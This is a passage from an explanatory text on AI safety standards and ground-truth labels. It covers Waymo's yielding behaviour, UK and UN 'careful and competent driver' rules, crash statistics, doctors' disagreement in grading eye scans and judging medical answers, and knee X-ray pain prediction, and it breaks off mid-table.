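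Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo does use a vision-language model trained with Gemini, Google's general AI model, to interpret unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. This makes tests like FairYield relevant, although the model only provides hints to the driving system and is too slow to control the car.

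Waymo's system can still inherit human habits when it trains on its own driving. If earlier versions learned to drive past pedestrians waiting to cross, the new recordings will contain that behaviour too. Whether training removes it depends on whether the Critic flags it as a mistake.

### Custom against law at a San Francisco crossing

In December 2024 the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that Waymo cars often did not stop for him at a marked crossing near his home. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, he stepped off the kerb and waited more than 20 times, and the car stopped about three times in ten. Fowler argues that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* notes that many human drivers in his video didn't stop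 either.

With about 20 attempts, the true rate at that crossing could be from roughly 15% to 50%. Fowler did not report a rate for human drivers, so the test cannot show whether Waymo's cars did better or worse. It does show that the cars often failed to do what Fowler says the law requires.

Waymo replied that its cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, such as forward movement, and that they might not stop if cars in the next lane aren't yielding. Stopping in that situation can be dangerous, because a pedestrian who walks in front of a stopped car may not see another one coming past it. But Phil Koopman, who researches autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, replied that Waymo's cars could stop conspicuously and encourage other drivers to do the same. His suggestion is plausible if Goddard and colleagues are right that drivers copy those ahead of them.

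Stopping when other drivers don't expect it also has risks. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) reports that a driver rear-ended a Waymo that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. The driver was cited for following too closely.

A car that judges intent from movement could also pass on human bias, even if it ignores skin colour. People for whom drivers often don't stop may learn to hesitate at the kerb. If the car treats hesitation as a sign that they don't intend to cross, it will stop for them less often too. Nobody has shown that Waymo's cars do this, but removing race from the system's inputs would not rule it out.

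### Assertive by design

A year after Fowler's test, Bindley (2025) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that Waymo's famously cautious cars had become more aggressive. One man said a car began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front on a crossing. Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which it needed to do to expand in San Francisco. He said cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

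Ludwick also said that road rules can conflict. Drivers should not cross a double yellow line, but they should not obstruct traffic either, so people drive around a stopped delivery truck, and Waymo's cars now do too. This conflict is a good reason to cross the line when the other lane is clear, but a weaker defence of driving past someone on a crossing, because letting a pedestrian cross is a lawful reason to hold up traffic.

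Waymo's designers decided that its cars should go around delivery trucks, just as Tesla's engineers once decided that its cars could roll through stop signs. The general increase in assertiveness was also deliberate, even if the company used recorded driving to achieve it. The crossing behaviour probably combines design and imitation. Designers chose to make stopping depend on the pedestrian's intent and on nearby cars, but the system may have learned from data how to recognise intent. Bindley also describes a Waymo making an illegal U-turn in front of two police officers. The car may have copied a driver, missed the sign or used a faulty map, and Ludwick would not discuss specific incidents.

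Waymo can reverse a choice like the one about delivery trucks by changing a rule or a reward. It has to notice a learned habit before it can correct it, and crash statistics may not reveal one. Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but crash statistics don't record a failure to yield to a pedestrian unless it leads to a crash.

Researchers could repeat the Portland experiment with Waymo cars and count human drivers at the same crossing for comparison. If the cars stopped for 60% of one group and 50% of another, each group would need to make nearly 400 crossings for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

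## The "careful and competent" driver in law

British law has long judged drivers against someone better than the average motorist. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of "a competent and careful driver", and dangerous if it falls far below that. Inexperience is no excuse, and in 1971 the Court of Appeal held a learner liable for a crash because she had not driven as well as a competent, experienced driver would have. But someone driving carefully who hits a child running out from behind a van, with no time to stop, has committed no offence.

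Parliament has now adopted this standard for self-driving cars. It applies to how a car drives, regardless of how the developer trained it. Tesla, for example, trains on customers' recordings, while Waymo trains partly with rewards in simulation. A developer who copies typical drivers therefore has to make the car drive better than they do.

### Three possible standards

The Law Commissions, the official bodies that advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, spent four years reviewing the law on automated vehicles. Their 2022 report considered three standards, which the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists in a consultation on safety principles:

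- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- overall, safer than the average human driver

Suppose a self-driving car misjudges a gap and causes a crash once every ten million miles. It fails the second standard, which requires that it never cause a crash. It meets the third if it has fewer crashes in total than human drivers do, even if no sensible person would have had some of those crashes. Whether it meets the first depends on how often careful people misjudge gaps, which they occasionally do.

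Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. The Commissions left the choice to ministers. The government at the time proposed the first standard, which 56% of respondents to its own consultation supported and 39% opposed.

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles with two aims: self-driving cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads should be safer with the cars than without them. Meeting the first aim doesn't guarantee the second, because cars that drove as well as such drivers could still make the roads more dangerous if they added enough traffic.

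Under the Act, a car drives "safely" if it meets an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" if its risk of breaking a traffic law is acceptably low. But once a car is on the road, a single traffic infraction gives the minister grounds to suspend or withdraw its authorisation.

### The 2026 consultation

In June 2026 the Department for Transport proposed to set the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers, and no higher. It considers that level better than average because the average includes people who can drive well but don't always take care, as well as people who are drunk, distracted or otherwise impaired.

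A few such drivers can raise the average crash rate a lot. Suppose people drive 90% of their miles carefully, with 2 crashes per million miles, and the other 10% with ten times that rate. The average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 crashes per million miles. A car with 3 crashes per million miles would crash about a fifth less often than average but 50% more often than the careful drivers.

The draft statement's ten principles describe good driving instead of setting a maximum crash rate. The first is to obey traffic law and the Highway Code, including speed limits. Tesla's request to exceed speed limits in Europe would be hard to reconcile with this, although the Act does not cover systems that a driver must supervise. The sixth rules out a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users, so fewer collisions with cars would not make up for more collisions with cyclists.

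Under the tenth principle, when a developer uses comparisons with human drivers, or data from them, to show that a car is safe, those drivers should be representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow the traffic rules. The principle concerns evidence of safety, but a developer could use the same criteria to choose which drivers' data to train on. That would remove some errors that many drivers make, such as rolling through stop signs, but not those that break no specific rule, such as passing parked vans too fast but within the speed limit.

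Some people suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or a record as good as that of the safest few per cent of drivers. The department declined to set one because it expects early British fleets to be too small to give statistically meaningful results, and because collision figures only become available after a minister has to decide whether to allow a car on the road.

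### Too low or too vague

One of the two main objections to the standard is that it is too low for machines that never get tired and can see in every direction. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summary of 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence records comparisons with rail and aviation, where the public expects much more than it does of motorists. The department replies that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard. When respondents described driving that was better than careful and competent, many listed the same behaviours as for careful and competent driving. The department also argues that extra British requirements would delay cars that could already be preventing injuries. That argument holds only if the cars are better than the drivers they would replace.

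The other objection is that the standard is vague. The department answers this by breaking the standard down into behaviours that an examiner can test, such as anticipating hazards. British driving-test officials have already adapted their assessment framework for this purpose. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch authority RDW is considering a more specific definition based on a driver good enough to enter the training programme for Dutch driving examiners. This standard is based on selected experts, and an examiner could at least identify who meets it.

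The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The next day, the transport-technology industry body ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), which supports the draft statement as a sensible foundation. The government does not appear to have published a final version by early December. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement before ministers can authorise any car under the Act.

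### What the public understands by it

Researchers held six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk to find out what "careful and competent" means to ordinary people, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports that the share of the 84 participants who considered it a reasonable benchmark rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards.

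The increase is partly a response to the explanation participants received in the workshops, where a graph placed the careful and competent driver well above the average one. The researchers found that people accepted the benchmark only once they understood this. Without the explanation, their views varied widely. One participant thought half of all drivers were careful and competent, while others wanted the standard to match the top 5%. Most participants who drove thought that most drivers already met the standard, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester thought so.

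The researchers recommend telling the public that the benchmark means "only the standard of the very best drivers". The consultation's explanation is less demanding. It mainly excludes people who are careless or impaired, so an attentive, sober driver of ordinary skill could meet it. The workshops are therefore weak evidence of public support for the standard the government proposed.

Participants became stricter when they judged a particular crash. They rarely accepted excuses and usually assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the crash. Knowing that a crash happened makes this easy to assume, and a regulator investigating a real collision could make the same mistake.

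In experiments reported in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018), the legal scholar Kevin Tobia asked some people to estimate the average amount of something, others to give the ideal amount, and others to say what amount would be reasonable. The reasonable amount tended to fall between the average and the ideal. Tobia concludes that people's idea of what is reasonable depends partly on what is common and partly on what is good.

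If people judge driving the same way, a bad habit that most drivers share will lower the standard, but it will affect a system that copies those drivers more. Suppose people think the ideal gap behind another car is three seconds, the average gap is one second, and they consider a gap halfway between the two, two seconds, reasonable. If the average falls to half a second, the reasonable gap falls to 1.75 seconds, while a system that copies typical drivers would leave half a second. A written rule, such as the Highway Code's advice to leave at least two seconds on a fast road, would not change. However, Tobia tested the word "reasonable", and people may understand "careful and competent" differently.

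### The United Nations regulations

The British standard closely matches a new international one. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous cars on 24 June 2026. The rules require a car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and they require its maker to support this with tests, an audited safety management system and monitoring after launch.

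The vote did not bring the regulation into force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives governments six months to object. The regulation, provisionally numbered 185, will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

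It also leaves open how a manufacturer should apply the standard. A British proposal for the accompanying guidance, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have manufacturers explain their method, which could use a list of behaviours or a reference driver. A reference driver is a mathematical model of a human driver that a computer can simulate in the same situation as the car.

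An older rule, UN Regulation 157, contains such a model. The regulation covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway without constant supervision. The model helps show which collisions a careful driver could prevent when, for example, another car cuts in. The modelled driver starts to react when the other car has drifted 37.5 centimetres from the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774g (about 7.6 metres per second squared). These values come largely from Japanese research on human drivers.

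Suppose the driver is doing 60 km/h when a car doing 40 km/h cuts in and keeps to that speed. The driver is closing on it at 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second.

| What the driver is doing | Time | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the danger | 0.4 s | 2.2 m |
| Moving to the brake | 0.75 s | 4.2 m |
| Building up to full braking | 0.6 s | 2.9 m |
| Braking fully until the speeds match | 0.4 s | 0.7 m |
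| Total | about 2.2 s | 10.0 m |

If the gap is more than 10 metres when the driver starts to react, a careful driver avoids the crash, so the automated system should too. If the gap is 8 metres, the model driver hits the other car at a relative speed of about 18 km/h, and the crash counts as unpreventable.

A driver looking at a phone who takes two seconds to start braking would need a gap of nearly 15 metres, while a computer that starts braking after half a second would need about 6.4 metres. The model therefore sets a stricter standard than distracted drivers meet, but it allows some crashes that a machine could prevent. It also begins when the other car starts to move across, so it does not account for a driver who saw traffic slowing in the next lane and had already dropped back. A later amendment added a second model that starts to brake gently as the gap becomes unsafe.

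### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo developed its own reference driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"). NIEON is never drunk, sleepy or looking away, but otherwise it reacts as people do. Its reaction time depends on how quickly the situation departs from what a driver would expect, so it responds sooner to a car that suddenly swerves than to one that drifts gradually. Waymo's researchers fitted NIEON to the reactions of attentive people in real crashes and near misses.

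In 2022, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo tested the NIEON model on computer reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. They replaced a driver who had to respond to someone else's dangerous move, first with NIEON and then with Waymo's software.

| Simulated driver | Crashes prevented | Reduction in the risk of serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| NIEON | 62.5% | 84% |
| Waymo's software | 75% | 93% |

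Constant attention alone would have prevented most of these crashes, which supports the department's view that a careful driver is much safer than the average one. Waymo's software did better, but the difference is one crash in eight in a small set, so it depends on a few cases. Waymo also built both drivers in the comparison.

The choice of crashes matters more, because every crash in the set is one that a human driver failed to avoid. Either simulated driver could only improve on the original result. The set contains no situations that people handle easily and a computer gets wrong, so a car could prevent more of these crashes than NIEON and still cause others that NIEON would avoid.

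### Fewer crashes than the average driver

Crash rates on real roads do include the new mistakes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers.

The main difficulty was that companies had to report even trivial bumps, while people fail to report about half of their crashes. So the researchers read each incident's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted the doubtful cases as crashes, which makes Waymo's record look slightly worse. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate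 was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%).

The advantage varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and there was almost no difference in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. The comparison excludes motorways, but Waymo and people may still have driven on different kinds of roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of people's crashes, and the researchers lacked the mileage figures needed to adjust for this.

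Teoh and colleagues point out that their benchmark is average human driving, including by drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, not how well a person could drive. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, likewise contrasts the cars with people who may be impaired, drowsy or inattentive. The legal standard excludes such drivers, so beating the average by 68% does not prove that Waymo meets it.

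A rough calculation shows how far the result goes towards it. If a share q of human miles is careless and each of those miles is r times as dangerous as a careful one, then

careful drivers' crash rate = average crash rate / (1 + q(r − 1)).

If 10% of miles are driven carelessly and those miles are 10 times as dangerous as the rest, careful drivers have 2.1 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is still 40% lower. Careful drivers would match Waymo only if the careless miles were about 23 times as dangerous as the rest. So Waymo probably has a lower crash rate than careful drivers too, unless it drives on much easier roads.

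Waymo's car does not appear to meet the second of the Law Commissions' standards, that of a driver who never causes a crash. The researchers judged that the car was the main contributor to 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly to another 5.

The data are also weak evidence about the worst outcomes. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the study, but average human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 in 50 million miles, and would have none about a third of the time. A fleet would have to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it was better than the average driver, and even farther to show that it was as good as a careful one. Waymo has since driven more than 200 million driverless miles, so an updated study could provide stronger evidence.

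The figures for people outside cars are just as uncertain. Waymo's cars hit one pedestrian, compared with about four expected at the human rate, and were in three crashes with cyclists, compared with two or three expected. These numbers are too small to show whether the cars meet the draft principle against raising the risk for any one group.

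## Whose grades count as correct for eye scans

A developer testing an AI system on eye scans usually has only doctors' opinions to compare it with. One example is diabetic retinopathy, which is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, but early treatment prevents most of this, so guidelines recommend yearly eye checks for people with diabetes. A doctor looks at a photograph of the retina and grades the disease as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (the stage at which abnormal new vessels grow). Patients with moderate or worse disease, or with swelling at the centre of the retina (macular oedema), are "referable", meaning they should see a specialist. Doctors often grade the same photograph differently, so the developer has to decide whose grade to treat as correct.

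### Majority vote in Google's 2016 study

*Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google's first widely known system was trained on 128,175 photographs. The researchers hired 54 American ophthalmologists and final-year trainees, collected three to seven grades for each photograph, and used the majority grade as the correct answer. For the larger of their two test sets, with 9,963 photographs, they chose the eight ophthalmologists who had been most consistent with themselves. A photograph counted as referable if at least half of the eight judged it to be.

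The doctors' average agreement was 77.7% on referable eyes and 97.4% on the others. All eight doctors agreed on only 19.6% of the referable eyes. Across all eyes, two doctors gave the same verdict on whether an eye was referable 95.9% of the time, and a doctor who saw a photograph twice repeated the verdict 95.8% of the time, but only 7.8% of the eyes were referable, and healthy eyes are easy to agree about.

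Measured against the ophthalmologists' majority grade, the network had a sensitivity of 97.5% (the share of referable eyes it flagged) and a specificity of 93.4% (the share of other eyes it did not flag). Gulshan and colleagues warned that it might do worse on subtle signs that most ophthalmologists would miss. Their test could not detect this because the majority grade counted as correct.

They also found that extra grades helped more with scoring than with training. Collecting more grades per training photograph did not improve the network. But when they scored a finished network against one doctor's grade per photograph instead of an average of 4.5, its measured performance fell by 36%. A network can average out random mistakes across thousands of training photographs, but a mistake in the reference standard causes a correct answer to be counted as wrong.

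### What specialists found by discussing the photographs

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017; journal version 2018), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared majority vote with adjudication. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 new photographs separately, then discussed every disagreement until they settled on one grade. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs without discussion. The table shows how many of the eyes with moderate or worse retinopathy each found, taking the adjudicated grade as correct.

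| Grader | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Each ophthalmologist | 75–76% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 84% |
| Each retina specialist, before discussion | 74–82% |
| Majority of the three specialists, before discussion | 88% |

The specialists helped set the standard, so the comparison favours them. Even so, their majority vote missed 25 of the 210 diseased eyes and graded 22 of them as completely healthy. One specialist who spots a faint sign loses a vote to two who don't, but can point out the sign in a discussion.

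The ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the adjudicated grade on 193 photographs. Most commonly, in 69 cases, the ophthalmologists missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are often the first sign of the disease. Another 39 cases involved artefacts such as dust on the lens, and in 33 of these the ophthalmologists graded the eye too severely. In 30 more, the dispute was whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, a distinction that can separate mild from moderate disease.

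Most of the three ophthalmologists' misses seem to be random errors. If they had missed diseased eyes independently, their majority decision would have found about 85% of them, close to the 84% it actually found. If they had all missed the same eyes, it would have found only about 75%. This calculation cannot detect signs of disease that the specialists also missed.

Adjudicating every training photograph would have cost too much, so Krause and colleagues adjudicated 3,737, or 0.22% of the total. They trained the network on more than 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades and used the adjudicated ones to choose its settings, such as how sharp the input images should be. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. The AUC for moderate or worse disease was 0.986, up from 0.942 with the 2016 design.

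More training data and a newer network design also contributed to that gain, so the experiment does not show how much came from adjudication. The clearest evidence for adjudication comes from comparing image resolutions. A microaneurysm fills one pixel or less at the 2016 system's resolution and about seven at the new one. For detecting mild or worse disease, sharper images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the adjudicated grades, but made little difference when measured against the majority grades. A developer who relied on majority vote might have concluded that sharper images weren't worth using.

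*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* later tested the system on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. A panel of international specialists decided the correct grades. The system's sensitivity for referable retinopathy was 97%, compared with 74% for the programme's ordinary graders. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 96% compared with their 98%.

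### Modelling each doctor separately

A majority vote discards the record of who gave which grade. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues kept that record in *Who Said What* (2017), using mostly the same training photographs as the 2016 study. Two doctors gave a photograph the same grade on the five-step scale only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who saw the same photograph again repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time. Both figures are much lower than the 95% above, partly because there are five possible answers instead of two and partly because about half of the training photographs showed disease.

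Guan and colleagues' network has 31 outputs, one for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 photographs and one for all the others combined. The outputs share the layers that process the image, but each learns only from the grades of its own doctor or group. For a new photograph, the network averages the 31 predicted grades. The researchers then gave each output a weight and adjusted the weights until the outputs for doctors who had not graded a photograph best predicted the grades of the doctors who had.

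A network trained on the doctors' average opinion gave the wrong grade for 23.83% of the test photographs. Simulating the doctors separately reduced this to 21.86%, and weighting them reduced it to 20.58%. Letting the weights vary between photographs did not help further. The improvement was real, because the test used adjudicated grades from specialists whose own grades the researchers had removed from the training data. This check mattered because the weights favour doctors who help to predict their colleagues, and so could have rewarded conformity.

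Guan and colleagues also trained a small network to read handwritten digits after changing 80% of the labels to random wrong ones. It misread only 8.23% of new digits, compared with 1.01% when every label was correct. As with the chess networks, it could learn despite the random errors because no single wrong answer was as common as the right one.

### Weighting graders without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. The method goes round in a loop:

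1. Estimate the true label of each photograph, starting with a majority vote.
2. Estimate each grader's error rates by comparing their grades with those labels.
3. Estimate the labels again, giving more weight to graders with lower error rates, and repeat until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the question is whether an eye is diseased, half of the eyes are, and each grader is equally accurate on diseased and healthy eyes. The correct weight for a grader who is right with probability p is the log-odds,

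ln(p / (1 − p)).

If grader A is right 90% of the time and graders B and C are each right 60% of the time, A's weight is about 2.2 and the others' are about 0.4 each. When A disagrees with both, A's weight exceeds their combined weight by 2.2 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 1.4, which corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, that A is right. The weighted vote therefore always follows A and is right 90% of the time, whereas a simple majority vote would be right 79% of the time.

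The method can discover that A is the best grader from how often the graders agree. If their errors are independent, A agrees with B 58% of the time and with C 58% of the time, but B and C agree with each other only 52% of the time. Three graders are enough to work out the accuracies exactly:

(2p_A − 1)² = (2 × 0.58 − 1)² / (2 × 0.52 − 1) = 0.64, so p_A = 0.9.

The loop gets there gradually, and Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". The first majority vote puts A's estimated accuracy at 82% and the other two graders' at 76%, so the method initially gives A only a 31% chance of being right against both. That chance rises to 41% and then 45% over the next rounds, passes 50% in the sixth, and keeps rising towards 80%.

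The full method estimates separate error rates for each true grade, which matters for eye scans because doctors are far more likely to miss disease in a diseased eye than to see it in a healthy one. Three graders might each find 75% of diseased eyes and wrongly flag 1% of healthy ones, roughly as in Krause and colleagues' study. Each "diseased" grade then multiplies the odds of disease by 0.75/0.01 = 75, and each "healthy" grade multiplies them by 0.25/0.99, or about a quarter. If one grader says "diseased" and two say "healthy", the odds rise nearly fivefold. If 210 of 1,813 eyes are diseased, as in that study, the eye has about a 38% chance of disease, but a majority vote would record it as healthy.

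Like the methods that infer robot operators' skill, this method can undervalue a lone expert, because it assumes that graders err independently. If B and C trained at the same hospital and never learned to spot a certain sign, it may rate them above A. *Variability in Grading Diabetic Retinopathy Using Retinal Photography* shows that graders who agree more with one another can be less accurate. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, trainee eye doctors scored 0.655 with one another and retina specialists scored 0.628, but the specialists were closer to the reference answers.

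Better labels do not always produce a much better network. Guan and colleagues tried a later method of the same type to estimate the true grades, and training on those estimates reduced the error only from 23.83% to 23.74%.

### Results in clinics in 2025 and 2026

Google's system has now screened more than 600,000 patients in India. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 of these patients from 45 sites. The system's sensitivity for severe or proliferative disease was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. It graded the few severe cases it missed as moderate, so every patient with severe disease still got a referral.

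Those figures leave out some of the hardest photographs. Three doctors graded each one, and the researchers excluded any on which the doctors couldn't reach a consensus. The figures also cover only photographs clear enough to grade. The system rejected 20.9% as ungradable, compared with 13.1% for the doctors. It refers those patients too, which is safe but adds to specialists' workload.

Other systems also perform well. Chen and Chen (2026), in *From validation to public health impact*, cite a pooled analysis of 34 real-world studies that found a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 89%, again on gradable photographs. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) reports that commercial systems tested on 1.2 million images from an NHS screening programme in London had high sensitivity for medium-risk and high-risk disease and performed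 similarly across population groups. However, AOP's *UK researchers test performance of AI algorithms* (2025) reports that only 8 of the 25 invited companies took part, and companies with weaker products had more reason to decline.

Mild disease remains harder to detect. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* covers 1,051 patients whom a system called DAIRET screened in 2025. The system detected all 25 referable cases but only about 53% of the 160 mild ones. That may be acceptable for deciding whom to refer, since patients with mild disease usually only need another photograph later.

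The grading criteria can matter as much as the grader. In a Dutch test of another system, IDx-DR, three retina specialists graded the patients under two sets of criteria. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that the system's sensitivity for referable disease was 91% under one set and 68% under the other.

A screening system can also help patients even if it doesn't grade more accurately than doctors. *AI辅助筛查有助于糖尿病患者及时接受眼科诊疗* (焦作网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a trial with 2,378 people at 24 Tanzanian hospitals. Among patients whose results called for a referral, 35.9% of those screened by AI saw an eye specialist within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of those screened the ordinary way. The researchers think this was partly because the AI gave its result at once, so staff could advise patients in person instead of telephoning them weeks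 later.

### Physicians judging written answers

Doctors also disagree about written medical advice, which has no five-step scale. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) scores a chatbot's responses against criteria that physicians wrote. To test the scoring, OpenAI asked physicians whether individual responses met these criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed 22.5% of the time.

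Agreement in 77.5% of cases is worse than it sounds. The physicians said that the criterion was met 77% of the time, and two people answering "met" at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. The physicians' agreement therefore covers only a little over a third of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. OpenAI reports lower agreement, 55% to 75%, probably because its main measure gives the rarer "not met" verdicts as much weight as the common "met" ones. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI used as an automatic grader, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

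Little of the disagreement came from a few unusually strict or lenient physicians. Differences in overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. The criterion used in a case explained at most 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, so more precise criteria may help less than one would hope.

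Later studies find similar limits:

- In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians marked the same answers as correct or incorrect, and any two agreed 84% of the time on average. They agreed much less about how difficult the questions were.
- *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared AI graders with physicians on five tasks. On one, the best model agreed with physicians 82% of the time and physicians agreed with each other 77% of the time. But no unmodified model matched physicians on all five tasks, and on a task where Gemini reached 68%, Claude and GPT-5 reached only 28% to 30%.
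- *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) measured how similarly clinicians ranked AI-written medical notes, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. As the notes improved and their scores bunched near the maximum, agreement between clinicians fell from 0.47–0.57 to 0.38–0.43.

Low agreement among physicians makes it hard to score a model that is as good as they are or better. Suppose each physician answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. Two physicians would agree 82% of the time, and a perfect model graded against either of them would score only 90%, even though it made no mistakes. A model that agrees with physicians more often than they agree with each other may be more accurate than they are, or may just be better at reproducing the errors they share.

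Borgohain and Mariathas suggest reporting scores separately for cases where physicians agree and cases where they don't. This would distinguish a model that disagrees with every physician from one that agrees with a minority of them.

### Which disagreements adjudication can settle

Adjudication works best on careless errors, because a doctor who overlooked a microaneurysm will usually accept it once a colleague points it out. In the eye study, doctors changed their own grade 29% of the time and differed from a colleague 45% of the time, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from individual doctors grading inconsistently. Some of those changes were probably close calls instead of slips. HealthBench has no corresponding figure because no physician judged the same case twice. For careless errors, averaging more independent grades is often cheaper than having doctors meet to agree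 on one.

Discussion can also resolve confusion about definitions. Some specialists in Krause and colleagues' study had been flagging macular oedema when they saw fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the retina's centre, rather than the one disc diameter in the protocol. They noticed the difference during adjudication and regraded the affected photographs.

Adjudication cannot supply missing information. Diagnosing macular oedema properly usually requires a three-dimensional view or scan, so three specialists can all agree on a flat photograph and still be wrong. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out something important, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. A developer can add the missing facts or ask the physicians to judge whether the response should have requested them. This would remove only part of the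 disagreement, because the type of uncertainty explained about 3% of the variation.

Doctors also differ in how cautious they are when information is missing. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had four AI models judge whether responses were too confident given what was missing. Of the 31 responses that all four models approved, one clinician approved 84% and a stricter one approved 74%. The two clinicians could discuss their differences and settle on a common standard of caution, but how much risk to accept is partly a question of values.

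Physicians in HealthBench disagreed in 13.4% of cases where even a fully informed doctor could not know the answer, almost the same rate as in cases with no uncertainty. One likely reason is that they were judging responses rather than choosing treatments. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a good answer should say the evidence is unsettled.

Adjudication can settle whether a response describes the uncertainty fairly, but not which treatment is better when the evidence is inconclusive. If six of ten specialists would operate and four would wait, a developer should record the split. Forcing them to agree on surgery would train the model to be more certain than the specialists are, and would mark it wrong whenever it recommended waiting.

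## Knee X-rays and heart attack tests scored by outcomes

Specialists who discuss a case cannot correct a mistake they all make, or a flaw in the scale they all use. A developer can look for such errors by training a system on what patients feel, or on what happens to them later. Researchers have done this with knee X-rays and tests for heart attacks. But outcome data also has flaws, because doctors' decisions often determine which outcomes get recorded.

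### Knee pain that the usual grade misses

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Black Americans report more knee pain than white Americans with the same grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, might make their pain worse, or their knees might have damage that the scale doesn't measure.

In 2021 Emma Pierson and colleagues tested these explanations by training a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from their X-rays, without using the radiologists' grades. The data came from 4,172 Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The researchers trained the network on 25,049 X-rays of 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 X-rays of the other 1,295.

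Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average than other patients'. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap only to 9.7 points, but adjusting for the network's score reduced it to 6.1.

| Gap in pain | Share explained by the radiologists' grade | Share explained by the network |
|---|---|---|
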